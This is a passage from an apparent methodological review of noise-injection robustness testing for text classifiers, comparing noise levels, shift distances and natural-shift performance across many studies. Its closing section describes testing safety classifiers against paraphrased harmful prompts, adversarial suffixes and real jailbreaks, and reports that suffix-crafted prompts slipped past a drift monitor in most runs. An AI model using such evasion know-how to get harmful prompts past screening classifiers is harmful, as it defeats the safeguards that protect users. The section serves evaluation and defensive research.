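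Wei and Zou's code makes the two-word case slightly less extreme, because its three-try limit causes it to skip one swap in eight on a two-word text. It attempts one swap at α = 0.5, which reverses 88% of such texts, and two at α = 1, which leave only 22% reversed. Search queries can be this short, but the premise holds for ordinary sentences at low α.

If the measured distance stops changing as noise increases, that is poor evidence that the data has stopped shifting. *SOL* also computed MAUVE, a score on which 1 means a perfect match, from the average of each text's vectors. The score was already close to zero when a marker token was inserted at a rate of 10%, so it could no longer separate moderate from severe corruption. An image experiment in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) had the opposite problem. The researchers added random noise to pictures of the digits 1, 3 and 8 and expected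 the MMD from the clean pictures to grow, but it stayed near zero even when the noise was as strong as the signal. Perhaps their representation or kernel is barely sensitive to that kind of noise.

### Distance from the test texts and distance from the training texts

Let P be the training distribution, C the distribution of the clean test texts and N the distribution of the corrupted ones. A noise program starts from the clean test texts, so the noise level α can at most track d(C, N), the distance between the clean and corrupted test texts. The distribution shift we want to measure is d(P, N), the distance between the training texts and the corrupted test texts. If the developers split one collection at random into training and test texts, C equals P and the two distances are the same. Many benchmark datasets are split roughly this way, so it is often reasonable to assume that C equals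 P.

It needs more care when the test texts come from another website or a later year. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality,

|d(P, C) − d(C, N)| ≤ d(P, N) ≤ d(P, C) + d(C, N)

Suppose the clean test texts are at a distance of 0.10 from the training texts, and noise moves them by 0.15. The corrupted texts are then between 0.05 and 0.25 from the training texts, so the noise may have halved the distance or more than doubled it.

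The inequality also shows when a higher level is certain to be further from the training data. Let N₁ and N₂ be the corrupted distributions at a lower and a higher level. The order is certain if

d(C, N₂) − d(C, N₁) > 2 d(P, C)

When d(P, C) = 0.10, two noise levels are guaranteed to be in the expected order only if their distances from the clean test texts differ by more than 0.20. Distances of 0.15 and 0.20 differ by only 0.05, so the order of those levels isn't guaranteed, though it may still be the expected one.

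Total variation, MMD and the Wasserstein distance satisfy the triangle inequality, but the squared MMD that many programs print doesn't. For example, squaring distances of 0.10 and 0.15 gives 0.0100 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.0325, but the squared distance from P to N can be as high as 0.25², or 0.0625. A tester therefore needs to take square roots before using the bound.

#### How deletion can bring texts closer

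In a hypothetical example, every training text has 20 words and every test text has 25. The program deletes each word with probability α. The table compares only text lengths, using the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average difference in length.

| Noise level α | Average length after deletion | Distance from clean test lengths | Distance from training lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 words | 0 | 5.0 |
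| 0.1 | 22.5 words | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 20 words | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 17.5 words | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 15 words | 10.0 | 5.0 |

As α rises from 0 to 0.2, the test texts get steadily further from their originals and closer to the training texts. At α = 0.4 they are as far from the training texts as they were before any deletion.

Deleting words can move texts toward the training distribution even when the comparison covers more than length. If every text were a string of words drawn independently from the same frequency list, deleting exactly five words from each 25-word text would reproduce the training distribution of 20-word texts, and total variation would fall from 1 to 0. Real deletions also break the grammar, so a representation that captures more than length might show the texts moving away.

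A milder version of this could occur in practice. If a tester trained a model on SST2 reviews, which average 18 words, and tested it on IMDB reviews, which average 233, deleting words from the IMDB reviews would move their average length towards the training average until α reached about 0.92. At that noise level hardly any review would be readable, which is a good reason not to rely on length alone.

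#### Which training data count

Most current classifiers are trained on at least two distributions. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge general collection of text, then fine-tune it on labelled examples of the task. Film reviews full of typing errors may be unlike anything in the fine-tuning set but still resemble many web pages in the pretraining data.

One answer is to measure from the fine-tuning set, since that is where the model learned the task. Gasparin and Detommaso (2024), in *Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models*, do this for each new text separately. They take the classifier's embedding of the text and compute its distance d to the nearest embeddings of training texts. They then lower the classifier's confidence as the distance grows:

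p′ = p e^(−φd) + (1/K)(1 − e^(−φd))

Here p is the original probability of a class, K is the number of classes, and φ sets how quickly confidence declines. p′ stays near p close to the training set and approaches 1/K, the probability for a random guess, far away from it.

The paper's example is the phrase "simple in form but rich with human events", which the classifier labels correctly with near-total confidence. When four words are misspelled, the classifier labels the phrase incorrectly with equally high confidence. The correction leaves confidence at 99% for the clean phrase and lowers it to 58% for the misspelled one. The formula implies that the weight e^(−φd) is about 0.98 for the clean phrase and 0.16 for the misspelled one. This method can distinguish between two texts that received the same α, but its distance measure doesn't account for the pretraining data.

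Some evidence suggests that pretraining matters too. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large number of captioned pictures. After adaptation to a new task, CLIP did well on ordinary test images and sometimes scored almost perfectly. But even a mild shift could hurt it disproportionately, compared with models trained from scratch, when that kind of shift was rare in its pretraining data. Distance from the adaptation data alone would not have predicted that difference.

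Fine-tuning also changes how familiar a fixed set of texts is to the model. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small code-writing model in two ways. In one version, the loss on unseen programs from the fine-tuning source fell by 0.269 per token, while the loss on four standard sets of test programs rose by 0.037 to 0.061. The change is mild, as the researchers say, but a noise level cannot reflect it because the test programs were the same before and after.

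### Equal levels and equal shifts

Using the same α for every operation is a sensible basis for comparison when there is no better unit. It gives each operation roughly the same number of edits, though a swap moves two words and synonym replacement can run out of eligible words. Even if the number of edits were equal, the operations might not move the data equally far.

*Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) measured the shifts in three test sets corrupted with four TextAttack programs at five intensities each. One program altered characters, one applied EDA, and the other two replaced words using WordNet or word vectors. The test sets were Emotion (tweets in six classes), AG-News (news in four topics) and QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

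They measured shift in two ways, both based on the classifier's output probabilities for the clean and noisy versions of each text. One was MMD. The other was the relative rise in entropy,

(H_noisy − H_clean) / H_clean

averaged over the texts. For BERT on Emotion, both measures rose with intensity for all four programs, which again supports the idea that more edits mean more distance. The programs didn't produce equal shifts, however. Character edits moved the outputs much further than the rest. Entropy was the more sensitive measure for character edits, EDA and WordNet, and MMD was the more sensitive one for replacements from word vectors.

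Datasets differ as well. The researchers used the measured shift to correct overconfidence through a "temperature" T, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A larger T gives less confident predictions. Their rule was

T_noisy = (1 + shift) × T_clean

so the average shift can be worked out approximately from the temperatures they report. Each column below should be read downwards, because the two measures have different scales.

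| Dataset | MMD, BERT | Entropy, BERT | MMD, RoBERTa | Entropy, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 0.51 | 1.31 | 0.52 | 1.18 |
| Emotion | 0.35 | 1.61 | 0.38 | 1.55 |
| AG-News | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

The same noise programs, at five intensities each, shifted AG-News far less than the other two datasets. For both models, QNLI shifted most when measured by MMD, and Emotion shifted most when measured by entropy. So the same noise level doesn't produce the same shift across datasets, and which dataset shifts most depends on the measure.

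These measures have weaknesses. They compare a model's outputs, not the texts, so the same noisy test set can have a different shift for every model. Relative entropy also depends on how confident the model was at the start, since a rise in entropy from 0.01 to 0.02 counts the same as one from 0.5 to 1. And if noise turned confident correct answers into equally confident wrong ones, the entropy wouldn't change. Still, correcting the confidence by entropy reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by an average of 46% compared with the best existing method, and correcting by MMD reduced it by 27%. MMD worked better on QNLI, and entropy on the other two datasets.

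#### One edited token, two orders of shift

Zhang, Peng and colleagues kept the amount of editing equal across two conditions by replacing one token in each of several thousand short programs. The token was an operator such as "<", a name or a number. In one condition, they drew the substitute at random from the same category as the original. In the other, they took it from the model's five most likely predictions for that position, excluding the original token.

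They then measured how far apart the random and plausible substitutes were on one of their four program sets. For each substitute, they used the model they started from to get its rank among the model's predictions and its probability. This measures a shift between two kinds of corruption, not between clean and corrupted programs.

| Replaced token | Median rank, random | Median rank, plausible | Rise in typical probability |
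|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 20.5 | 2 | about 975 times |
| Name | 39 | 2 | about 494 times |
| Number | 3 | 2 | about 13 times |

By rank, the names shifted most. By probability, the operators did.

The researchers had trained a model to distrust wrong tokens by showing it random replacements, and wanted to know whether it had only learned to recognise random noise. If so, its advantage should shrink most where plausible substitutes differ most from random ones. One measure of that advantage, the gap in confidence between right and wrong tokens, kept 65.5% of its size for names but only 31.1% for operators. This result supports the random-noise explanation if the shift is measured by probability, which puts operators further from the random replacements, but counts against it if the shift is measured by rank, which puts names further away. The researchers sensibly decline to use the comparison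 as evidence either way.

#### The effect of the representation

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) suggests that such disagreements depend more on the embedding model than on the distance formula. It compared text generators using four distances, including MAUVE, the Fréchet distance and MMD, on embeddings from five different models. With the embedding model fixed, the four distances ranked the generators almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. Changing the embedding model moved several generators substantially up or down the ranking. The study ranked generators rather than noise levels, but a distance between clean and corrupted reviews also depends on the embedding model.

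The position of the edits can matter for the same reason. The standard version of MAUVE represents a text by GPT-2's vector for the last token. *SOL* reports that this version didn't detect replaced tokens near the beginning of long texts, while the paper's own distance did. Two test sets with the same share of altered words could therefore get quite different MAUVE scores if the edits fell near the beginning in one set and near the end in the other.

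### Greater shift and lower accuracy

In the simplest cases, accuracy falls as the shift grows. Zhang, Yao and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy on the Emotion dataset dropped from 93.1% on clean tweets to 67.8% at a 20% rate of character edits and 31.2% at 50%, while MMD rose.

A classifier's accuracy can't change by more than the total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions, so a tiny shift can't do much harm. But a large shift by this measure can still be harmless. For example, adding a stray comma to every review may leave every prediction unchanged.

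Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, provide the best evidence for a link. They wanted to know why a model copes with some kinds of noise and not others, and suspected that models suffer most from noise they can easily recognise. They call this "learnability" and measure it as follows:

1. Give every training text a random label, 0 or 1, regardless of its content.
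2. Add the noise to each text labelled 1, with probability p.
3. Train the model to predict the random labels. Only the noise can help it, because the labels have no other connection with the texts.
4. Take test texts labelled 1. Measure how often the model answers 1 when they contain the noise and how often it does so when they are clean.

Learnability is the share of noisy texts for which the model answers 1, minus the share of clean texts for which it does. If those shares are 95% and 10%, learnability is 0.85. The researchers repeat this for several values of p and summarise the results in a single score. Separately, they train the model on clean texts with the correct labels and measure how much accuracy it loses on noisy ones.

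Learnability at a given p is closely related to the shift distances of the previous section. If a classifier labels a fraction a of noisy texts and a fraction b of clean texts as noisy, its accuracy on equal numbers of each is t = (a + 1 − b)/2. Then 2t − 1 = a − b, which is the classifier-based estimate of total variation from below. In effect, Zhang, Pan and colleagues tested whether noise that causes a larger shift, as far as a given model can detect, also reduces that model's accuracy more.

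Across four models, eight kinds of noise and three datasets, they found that higher learnability went with larger losses, and the relationship was statistically significant. This supports premise 4, but it compares different kinds of noise, not different levels of one kind. Most of the eight kinds alter characters, capitals or punctuation, and only word shuffling closely resembles the word operations discussed here. The pairs of models and noise types also aren't independent observations, because they share models and datasets.

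The same results count against premise 3. On IMDB, the summary score for shuffled words was 1.766 for BERT and 0.594 for TextRNN, an older and simpler network. For doubled punctuation, the order reversed, with 1.347 for BERT and 2.050 for TextRNN. Shuffled reviews can therefore score as very unusual with one model and fairly ordinary with another.

#### When the smaller shift does more harm

In the altered programs of Zhang, Peng and colleagues, by contrast, the less surprising corruption was harder to repair. By both of their measures, plausible substitutes are less surprising to the model than random ones. After four rounds of correction, the original model fixed 21.2% of the plausibly altered programs and 25.9% of the randomly altered ones.

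The two sets contained different programs, and repairing code isn't classification, but the explanation probably applies to text classifiers too. A wrong token that looks out of place shows where the damage is, while one that fits its surroundings can mislead the model. In a film review, replacing "superior" with "clumsy" looks more natural than replacing it with "superscript", and is much more likely to change the predicted sentiment.

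#### Similar accuracy at one level, different accuracy at the next

Even if every model's accuracy falls steadily as the shift grows, it can fall faster for some models than for others. Li, Hong and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits in ten steps. They trained models on the clean images and the lightest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to help models cope with new data. For each method, they picked the three models out of 20 that did best at step 4 and tested them at steps 5 and 6. The noise strength below is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

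| Training method and network | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD, small network | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup, small network | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Spectral decoupling, ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at 0.32 and more than 10 points behind at 0.48. The two ResNet-50 rows start within half a point of each other and end almost 22 points apart. Picking models by their score at 0.32 may exaggerate the drop that follows, but the researchers picked every method's models the same way, so this doesn't readily explain why some methods' scores fall so much faster than others'.

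The experiment used images, and many text curves are smoother, but it is still a reason not to extrapolate. A tester who finds two classifiers equal up to α = 0.2 can't assume they will be equal at 0.3, or in use on texts whose shift is somewhat larger than any in the test.

### What the level can still do

Despite these objections, α is still useful. It is easy to set, and a tester can choose it before collecting any data. Another laboratory with the same program and settings can reproduce the test without agreeing on an embedding model or a kernel. A shift distance requires both choices and a large sample of texts. *SOL* recommends 5,000 texts from each distribution for its own distance.

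Within one operation on one test set, α also usually puts the conditions in a sensible order. Li, Hong and colleagues require only that their own noise steps be in order. They consider one type of shift at a time and let the degrees be any numbers that preserve the order of the datasets. On that view, α = 0.2 is a heavier condition than α = 0.1, but there is no reason to call it twice the shift or to equate it with α = 0.2 for another operation.

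### Reporting the level and the shift together

A tester can keep these advantages and still measure the shift. The following procedure takes little more work than an ordinary noise test:

1. Report the operation, its settings and α, and save the corrupted texts.
2. Compare each corrupted text with its original and report the realised rate.
3. Choose one representation and one distance, and keep every setting fixed for the whole study.
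4. Compute a clean baseline from repeated random splits of the training texts.
5. Using sets of the same size, compute the distance from the training texts to the clean test texts, then to the corrupted copy at each level.
6. Report accuracy against both α and the distance.

Someone using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare noise levels should keep every setting fixed, including the kernel width, which could be set once from the clean training texts, for instance. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) describes a version of MMD that resets the width of its Gaussian kernel for each comparison, using the median distance between all the embeddings involved. If every distance in one comparison were twice as large as in another, the width would double too, and the two MMD values would be identical.

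A reader needs the baseline to judge whether the other distances are large. In *SOL*, the baseline distance between two separate samples of 5,000 real web texts was 2.07, while the output of an ordinary language model was 22.2 from the real texts.

The table shows what a report might contain for a film-review classifier. All the figures are invented. The distance is MMD with a fixed embedding model and kernel, and each set has 2,000 texts. In 20 random splits of the training texts, the distance ranged from 0.01 to 0.03.

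| Operation | α | Realised rate | Distance from training texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.03 | 90% |
| Deletion | 0.1 | 10% | 0.09 | 86% |
| Deletion | 0.2 | 20% | 0.16 | 81% |
| Deletion | 0.3 | 30% | 0.22 | 76% |
| Synonym replacement | 0.1 | 6% | 0.05 | 88% |
| Synonym replacement | 0.2 | 12% | 0.08 | 86% |
| Synonym replacement | 0.3 | 19% | 0.12 | 84% |
| Random swap | 0.2 | 33% | 0.03 | 84% |

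The clean test texts, at 0.03, are at the upper end of the baseline range, so they show no clear sign of differing from the training texts. If they had been at 0.10, the tester would have had to account for a shift that existed before adding any noise.

At α = 0.2, deletion lowers accuracy by 9 points and synonym replacement lowers it by 4, but the two curves nearly coincide when accuracy is plotted against distance. Synonym replacement gives 84% accuracy at a distance of 0.12, and a straight line between the first two deletion results gives almost exactly the same accuracy there. In this invented example, the gap at equal α reflects how far each operation moved the texts, and the classifier is no worse at handling missing words than unfamiliar ones.

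The swap row doesn't fit that pattern. Accuracy fell by 6 points, several times its standard error, but the distance stayed within the baseline range. The embedding model must have been largely insensitive to a change in word order that affected the classifier. The tester could repeat the measurement with a representation that includes pairs of neighbouring words. The tester could also have people relabel a sample of the swapped reviews, in case some of the 6 points come from reviews whose original label is no longer correct.

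## Whether artificial noise predicts performance on naturally different text

Developers usually want to know how a classifier will perform on texts by other writers, on other topics, from a later year or from another website. Such a change is a natural shift if people wrote the new texts for their own purposes and no tester altered them. Noise injection can stand in for natural shift only if models that perform well on noisy texts also perform well on naturally shifted ones. Researchers have to test this by experiment, even where a higher noise level moves the texts further from the training data.

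### Changes of style and changes of class

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into two groups. Background features φ_b, such as genre, are independent of the label y, and semantic features φ_s, such as words of praise, are not:

p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b), p(φ_s | y) ≠ p(φ_s)

A background shift mainly changes background features, which don't identify the class. If a classifier trained on film reviews receives book reviews, "book" replaces "movie", but "best" and "beautifully" still express praise. In a semantic shift, the features that identify the class change, most obviously when a new class appears, such as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

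Word noise can't simulate a new class, because the tester keeps the original set of labels. It can damage semantic features, for example by deleting "superior" from the film review, but removing evidence for an existing class doesn't add evidence for a new one.

Some word edits resemble background shifts. Synonym replacement roughly imitates a writer with a different vocabulary, and repeated words are a common typing slip. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests for large language models, bases its score for robustness to unfamiliar distributions partly on film-review sentences with substitutions such as "doth" for "do". Random deletion is less realistic, because Wei and Zou's program is as likely to delete "superior" as "the", while people writing notes in a hurry drop "the" far more often.

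The medical test by Ming and colleagues more closely resembles a change of topic, because it swaps topical terms but keeps the study design, which determines the label. These swaps lowered scores more than synonyms did. When synonyms replaced 30% of the eligible terms, the models' curves partly overlapped. The models trained with masked terms scored clearly higher than the others only at 50% and 100%, so a test limited to low replacement levels could have missed the difference.

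Arora and colleagues also measured how natural background shifts affect accuracy. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. Separately, they trained GPT-2 on the first dataset's texts and used its perplexity to detect texts from the second. The table shows six of their twelve dataset pairs. SST-2, IMDB and Yelp contain reviews, and the other three datasets are for natural language inference. An AUROC of 50 means detection is no better than chance.

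| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC for spotting the new texts | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | +0.6 points |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | −1.8 points |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | −9.3 points |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | −22.6 points |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | −8.3 points |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | +6.9 points |

GPT-2 distinguished Yelp's business reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, but the film-review classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp than on film. Over all twelve pairs, the correlation between how easily GPT-2 distinguished the new texts and how much accuracy fell is only about 0.3. The classifier trained on SNLI lost 22.6 points on RTE and 12.2 on MNLI, so a single robustness curve couldn't have predicted both losses without information about the new texts. Part of the change on RTE may come from its labels, since RTE has two classes and the other two datasets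 have three.

### Noise modelled on real mistakes

Testers can make artificial noise more realistic by copying real writers' mistakes. Náplava and colleagues take error rates from corrected writing and also count how often each of eight kinds of error occurs: accents, capitals, spelling, prefixes and suffixes, punctuation, spacing, word order, and commonly confused words or phrases. The resulting probabilities form a profile of one group of writers, such as Czech schoolchildren or adults learning English, and a program uses that profile to corrupt clean text.

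Performance fell roughly in proportion to the share of edited tokens, up to 30%. Profiles with different mixes of errors gave similar declines, and the researchers conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix. This is probably the best support for summarising noise by a single number, but the trend comes from grammatical analysis, name recognition and translation, none of which classifies whole texts. In their other results, the kind of error sometimes mattered a great deal. Stripping every accent from informal Czech text lowered a translation system's score by about 10 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, and capitalisation errors were especially harmful to name recognition.

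Náplava and colleagues sensibly recommend testing near the error rate of the intended users, which gives the noise level a basis that most tests lack. But a fluent reviewer who writes about kitchen knives instead of films may make no errors, and an error profile can't represent that change of topic.

For *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (Krone, Sengupta and Mansour, 2021), trained annotators at Amazon rewrote about 200 requests from each of two datasets, ATIS (air travel) and Snips (voice-assistant commands), using synonyms, paraphrases or abbreviations. A program inserted misspellings that real people had made. The researchers then tested BERT models that classify what the user wants. They also trained further models on text with artificial variation of the same kind, and the last column shows their results.

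| Variation | ATIS, original | ATIS, varied | Snips, original | Snips, varied | ATIS, varied, after training on artificial variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 96.9% | 57.6% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 90.4% |
| Abbreviations | 96.0% | 86.5% | 97.9% | 96.9% | 88.9% |
| Paraphrases | 97.1% | 90.9% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Misspellings | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 97.8% |

When people replaced words with synonyms, the ATIS model's score fell by 39 points and the Snips model's by half a point. The ATIS model had learned to connect "flight" with one class and "plane" with another, so swapping the two words changed its prediction. Krone and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the narrow wording of ATIS. In the parts of the requests that annotators could edit, ATIS has about half as many distinct words as Snips.

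The last column supports using artificial noise, at least for training. Training on artificial synonyms prepared the model for most of what the annotators wrote. These synonyms came from WordNet, and a language model chose the most predictable candidate. Training on artificial paraphrases, made by translating requests into Chinese and back, gave no such benefit. The experiment doesn't show whether a test with artificial synonyms would have predicted the fall to 57.6%, because the researchers used the artificial versions only in training. The annotators' requests are more natural than a program's output, but they were written to instructions and are not samples of live traffic.

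### A large comparison with images

The most direct test of this question used photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including artificial corruptions, adversarial attacks and newly collected pictures.

They first had to separate robustness from general skill. In their example, one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on shifted data, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, although it lost far more. They therefore fitted a curve β through the results of ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on the standard test. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

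ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted data. If ordinary models that score 80% and 90% on the standard test typically score 70% and 79% on the shifted data, then a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of +5 points. A model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −3 points.

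Taori and colleagues then compared effective robustness under artificial changes with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. Several models did unusually well on corrupted photographs but gained little or nothing on the new ones. By contrast, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly among ordinary models.

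That near-perfect fit is also a reason to be cautious about the low correlations. If nearly all models lie close to the curve, there is little effective robustness to predict, and small chance errors can hide a real relationship. The researchers also averaged many corruptions together. Some single corruptions, such as brightness changes, were considerably more predictive than others, though none was reliable for every natural shift. Adversarially trained models showed 5 to 7 points of effective robustness on average to small changes between neighbouring video frames, but most were less accurate overall than the models they were meant to improve.

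There is less direct evidence for text, and the two translation studies that these papers cite had different results. Taori and colleagues cite Belinkov and Bisk, who found limited transfer of robustness between artificial and natural one-word substitutions. Krone and colleagues cite Karpukhin and colleagues, who found that training on artificial noise improved robustness to natural noise. Both findings could be true, since training on varied noise may help in general even if training on one kind of artificial edit does not.

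### Text from other sources

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested robustness to natural shifts in text, without adding noise, in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. They trained T5-large, a language model, on Amazon product reviews and tested it on seven sentiment datasets. Similarity in the table is the cosine similarity between the average embeddings of two datasets, multiplied by 100.

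| Test data | Classes | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (product reviews) | 3 | 100 | 90.9% |
| DSC (product reviews) | 2 | 86.0 | 95.6% |
| DynaSent (sentences chosen or written to be difficult) | 3 | 57.3 | 47.4% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3 | 49.2 | 89.3% |
| IMDb (long film reviews) | 2 | 36.7 | 92.7% |
| SST (short film reviews) | 3 | 33.7 | 75.2% |
| SemEval (tweets) | 3 | 24.7 | 49.9% |

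The model did better on IMDb's film reviews than on product reviews like those it was trained on, but it lost almost half its accuracy on tweets. Of the six other datasets, DynaSent is the second most similar to the product reviews but has the lowest accuracy. These differences have several causes. IMDb and DSC have no neutral class, which makes them easier. SST and IMDb both contain film reviews, but SST's are much shorter.

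Yuan and colleagues then built a benchmark from the datasets that caused the largest drops in performance, subject to limits on similarity. The average drop on this benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of how much performance a typical product would lose on text from typical new customers.

They also varied a model's size and training to see whether better scores on familiar data went with better scores on new data. For sentiment, the relationship was linear. For one pair of inference datasets, as accuracy on the familiar data improved, accuracy on the new data first fell, then rose. *GLUE-X* (2022), which covers 21 models and eight classification tasks, found a linear relationship in most cases, though its strength depended mainly on which new dataset was used.

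So clean accuracy is a reasonable predictor of accuracy on new text, and a noise test is worth running for this purpose only if it improves on that prediction. A text version of the image study would test many classifiers on clean text, on text altered by each noise operation at several levels, and on several natural datasets. The results could show whether models that do better under noise than their clean accuracy predicts also do better than predicted on text from new sources.

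*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison using attacks instead of random noise. It compares scores on attacked prompts with scores on Flipkart product reviews and medical cases. The correlation was roughly zero for Llama-2-7b, negative for Llama-2-13b and positive for Mixtral-8x7b. All three results are weak evidence, because each correlation comes from running one model in a few ways, with and without two methods meant to improve robustness, and the natural data included only 300 reviews and 100 medical cases. The design can show whether a method that helps with attacks also helps with new data, but not whether a model that resists attacks better than another also does better on new data.

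All these models are now old, and more recent studies address the question less directly. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions and found that scores dropped significantly while the ranking of models stayed fairly stable. If the same holds under natural shift, the clean test ranks models roughly correctly but overstates how well they will perform. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) studies natural and artificial changes to reading passages side by side, making the artificial edits at nlpaug's default rate of 30%. It gives two examples of naturally altered passages that cause errors in large language models, but these don't show how common such errors are.

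### What natural test sets can't offer

Defenders of artificial noise reasonably argue that it isolates one cause of failure, whereas T5-large's poor result on tweets could have several. Krone and colleagues could trace the ATIS failure to words such as "flight" because the annotators had changed little else. A tester can also raise the noise level in steps, but can't adjust the difference between tweets and Amazon reviews in the same way.

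Natural test sets also cost more, because someone has to find and label the texts. Krone and colleagues limited their sets to about 200 requests per dataset because of the expense. Natural test sets can also go out of date. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) argues that further work with some popular pairs of training and test sets is unlikely to reveal much about robustness to new domains.

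Noise injection reduces labeling work less than it seems to, because the original labels must still be correct after the edits, and only human readers can confirm that. A well-made natural test set is better in this respect. Taori and colleagues chose image datasets whose labels people had reviewed thoroughly, so an ideal classifier would lose little or no accuracy on them.

Noise injection is more useful than a labelled sample from the new source for finding out what a classifier depends on, but the sample gives a better estimate of the classifier's accuracy on that source. Even a few hundred labelled texts are enough to estimate accuracy to within about 5 percentage points, a precision that no robustness curve in these studies could reliably give.

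### Classifiers that screen text for harm

Safety classifiers check users' prompts to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answers, for harmful content. Their operators expect the incoming text to change but rarely get correct labels in time to notice a fall in accuracy.

Artificial rewording is one way to test such classifiers in advance. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) translates one sentence of a text into German and back into English, or has GPT-3.5 paraphrase it, and measures the change in the classifier's average output. This average can hide errors that cancel out. For example, it hardly changes if rewording makes the classifier pass five harmful texts it had blocked and block five harmless ones it had passed.

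Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, takes a different approach and watches the classifier's scores during use. The main monitor works like this:

1. Save the first w scores as a reference, where w is 100 or 200.
2. Keep a sliding window of the latest w scores.
3. Compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D = maxₓ |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|, where F_w(x) and F_ref(x) are the shares of scores up to x in the window and in the reference.
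4. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a threshold set from 50 streams of harmless prompts.

Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of these kinds:

- **Paraphrases.** GPT-4o reworded harmful prompts, though 14–20% of its outputs were refusals.
- **Code-switching.** The prompts were in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore, and again many were refusals.
- **Long contexts.** Harmful passages sat inside harmless text, but the program kept only the first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 examples contained nothing harmful.
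- **Adversarial suffixes.** A search program had added strings of characters that lower the score of one of the classifiers, DeBERTa.
- **Real jailbreaks.** These are genuine attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards, taken from public collections.

Only the jailbreaks are natural text, and Leong introduces them all at once at a chosen point. Leong calls this condition "temporal", but the prompts aren't in date order, so it doesn't test how traffic changes from month to month.

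The table gives the average number of new prompts before an alarm, and the share of harmless streams that set off a false one.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Code-switching | Long contexts | Suffixes | Real jailbreaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 36.5 | 23.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 25.3 | 24.8 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 27.9 | 42.4 | 3.0% |
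| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.7 | 27.6 | 8.0% |

How quickly a monitor reacted to artificial paraphrases also predicted imperfectly how quickly it reacted to real jailbreaks. ShieldGemma's monitor was the slowest on paraphrases, but Llama Guard's was the slowest on jailbreaks.

The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), meaning that it raised an alarm after the new prompts began and raised none on a matching harmless stream. Every run eventually raised an alarm, so the 106 failures were all alarms at the wrong time or on the wrong stream. The false-alarm rates apply to streams of only 500 prompts. At those rates, the operator of a service that received 50,000 prompts a day could expect roughly two false alarms a day with Text-Moderation and nearly ten with DeBERTa. Leong also points out that the harmless streams overlapped with the data used to set the thresholds, so the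 rates aren't an independent estimate.

An alarm here can go off even when the classifier is as accurate as before. The streams go from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, and a classifier that works well scores the harmful ones higher, which is enough to set off the alarm. If the new prompts fool the classifier, there may be no alarm at all. Leong tested this with 22 prompts whose suffixes had made DeBERTa rate them as safe. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs because their scores looked like those of ordinary harmless prompts.

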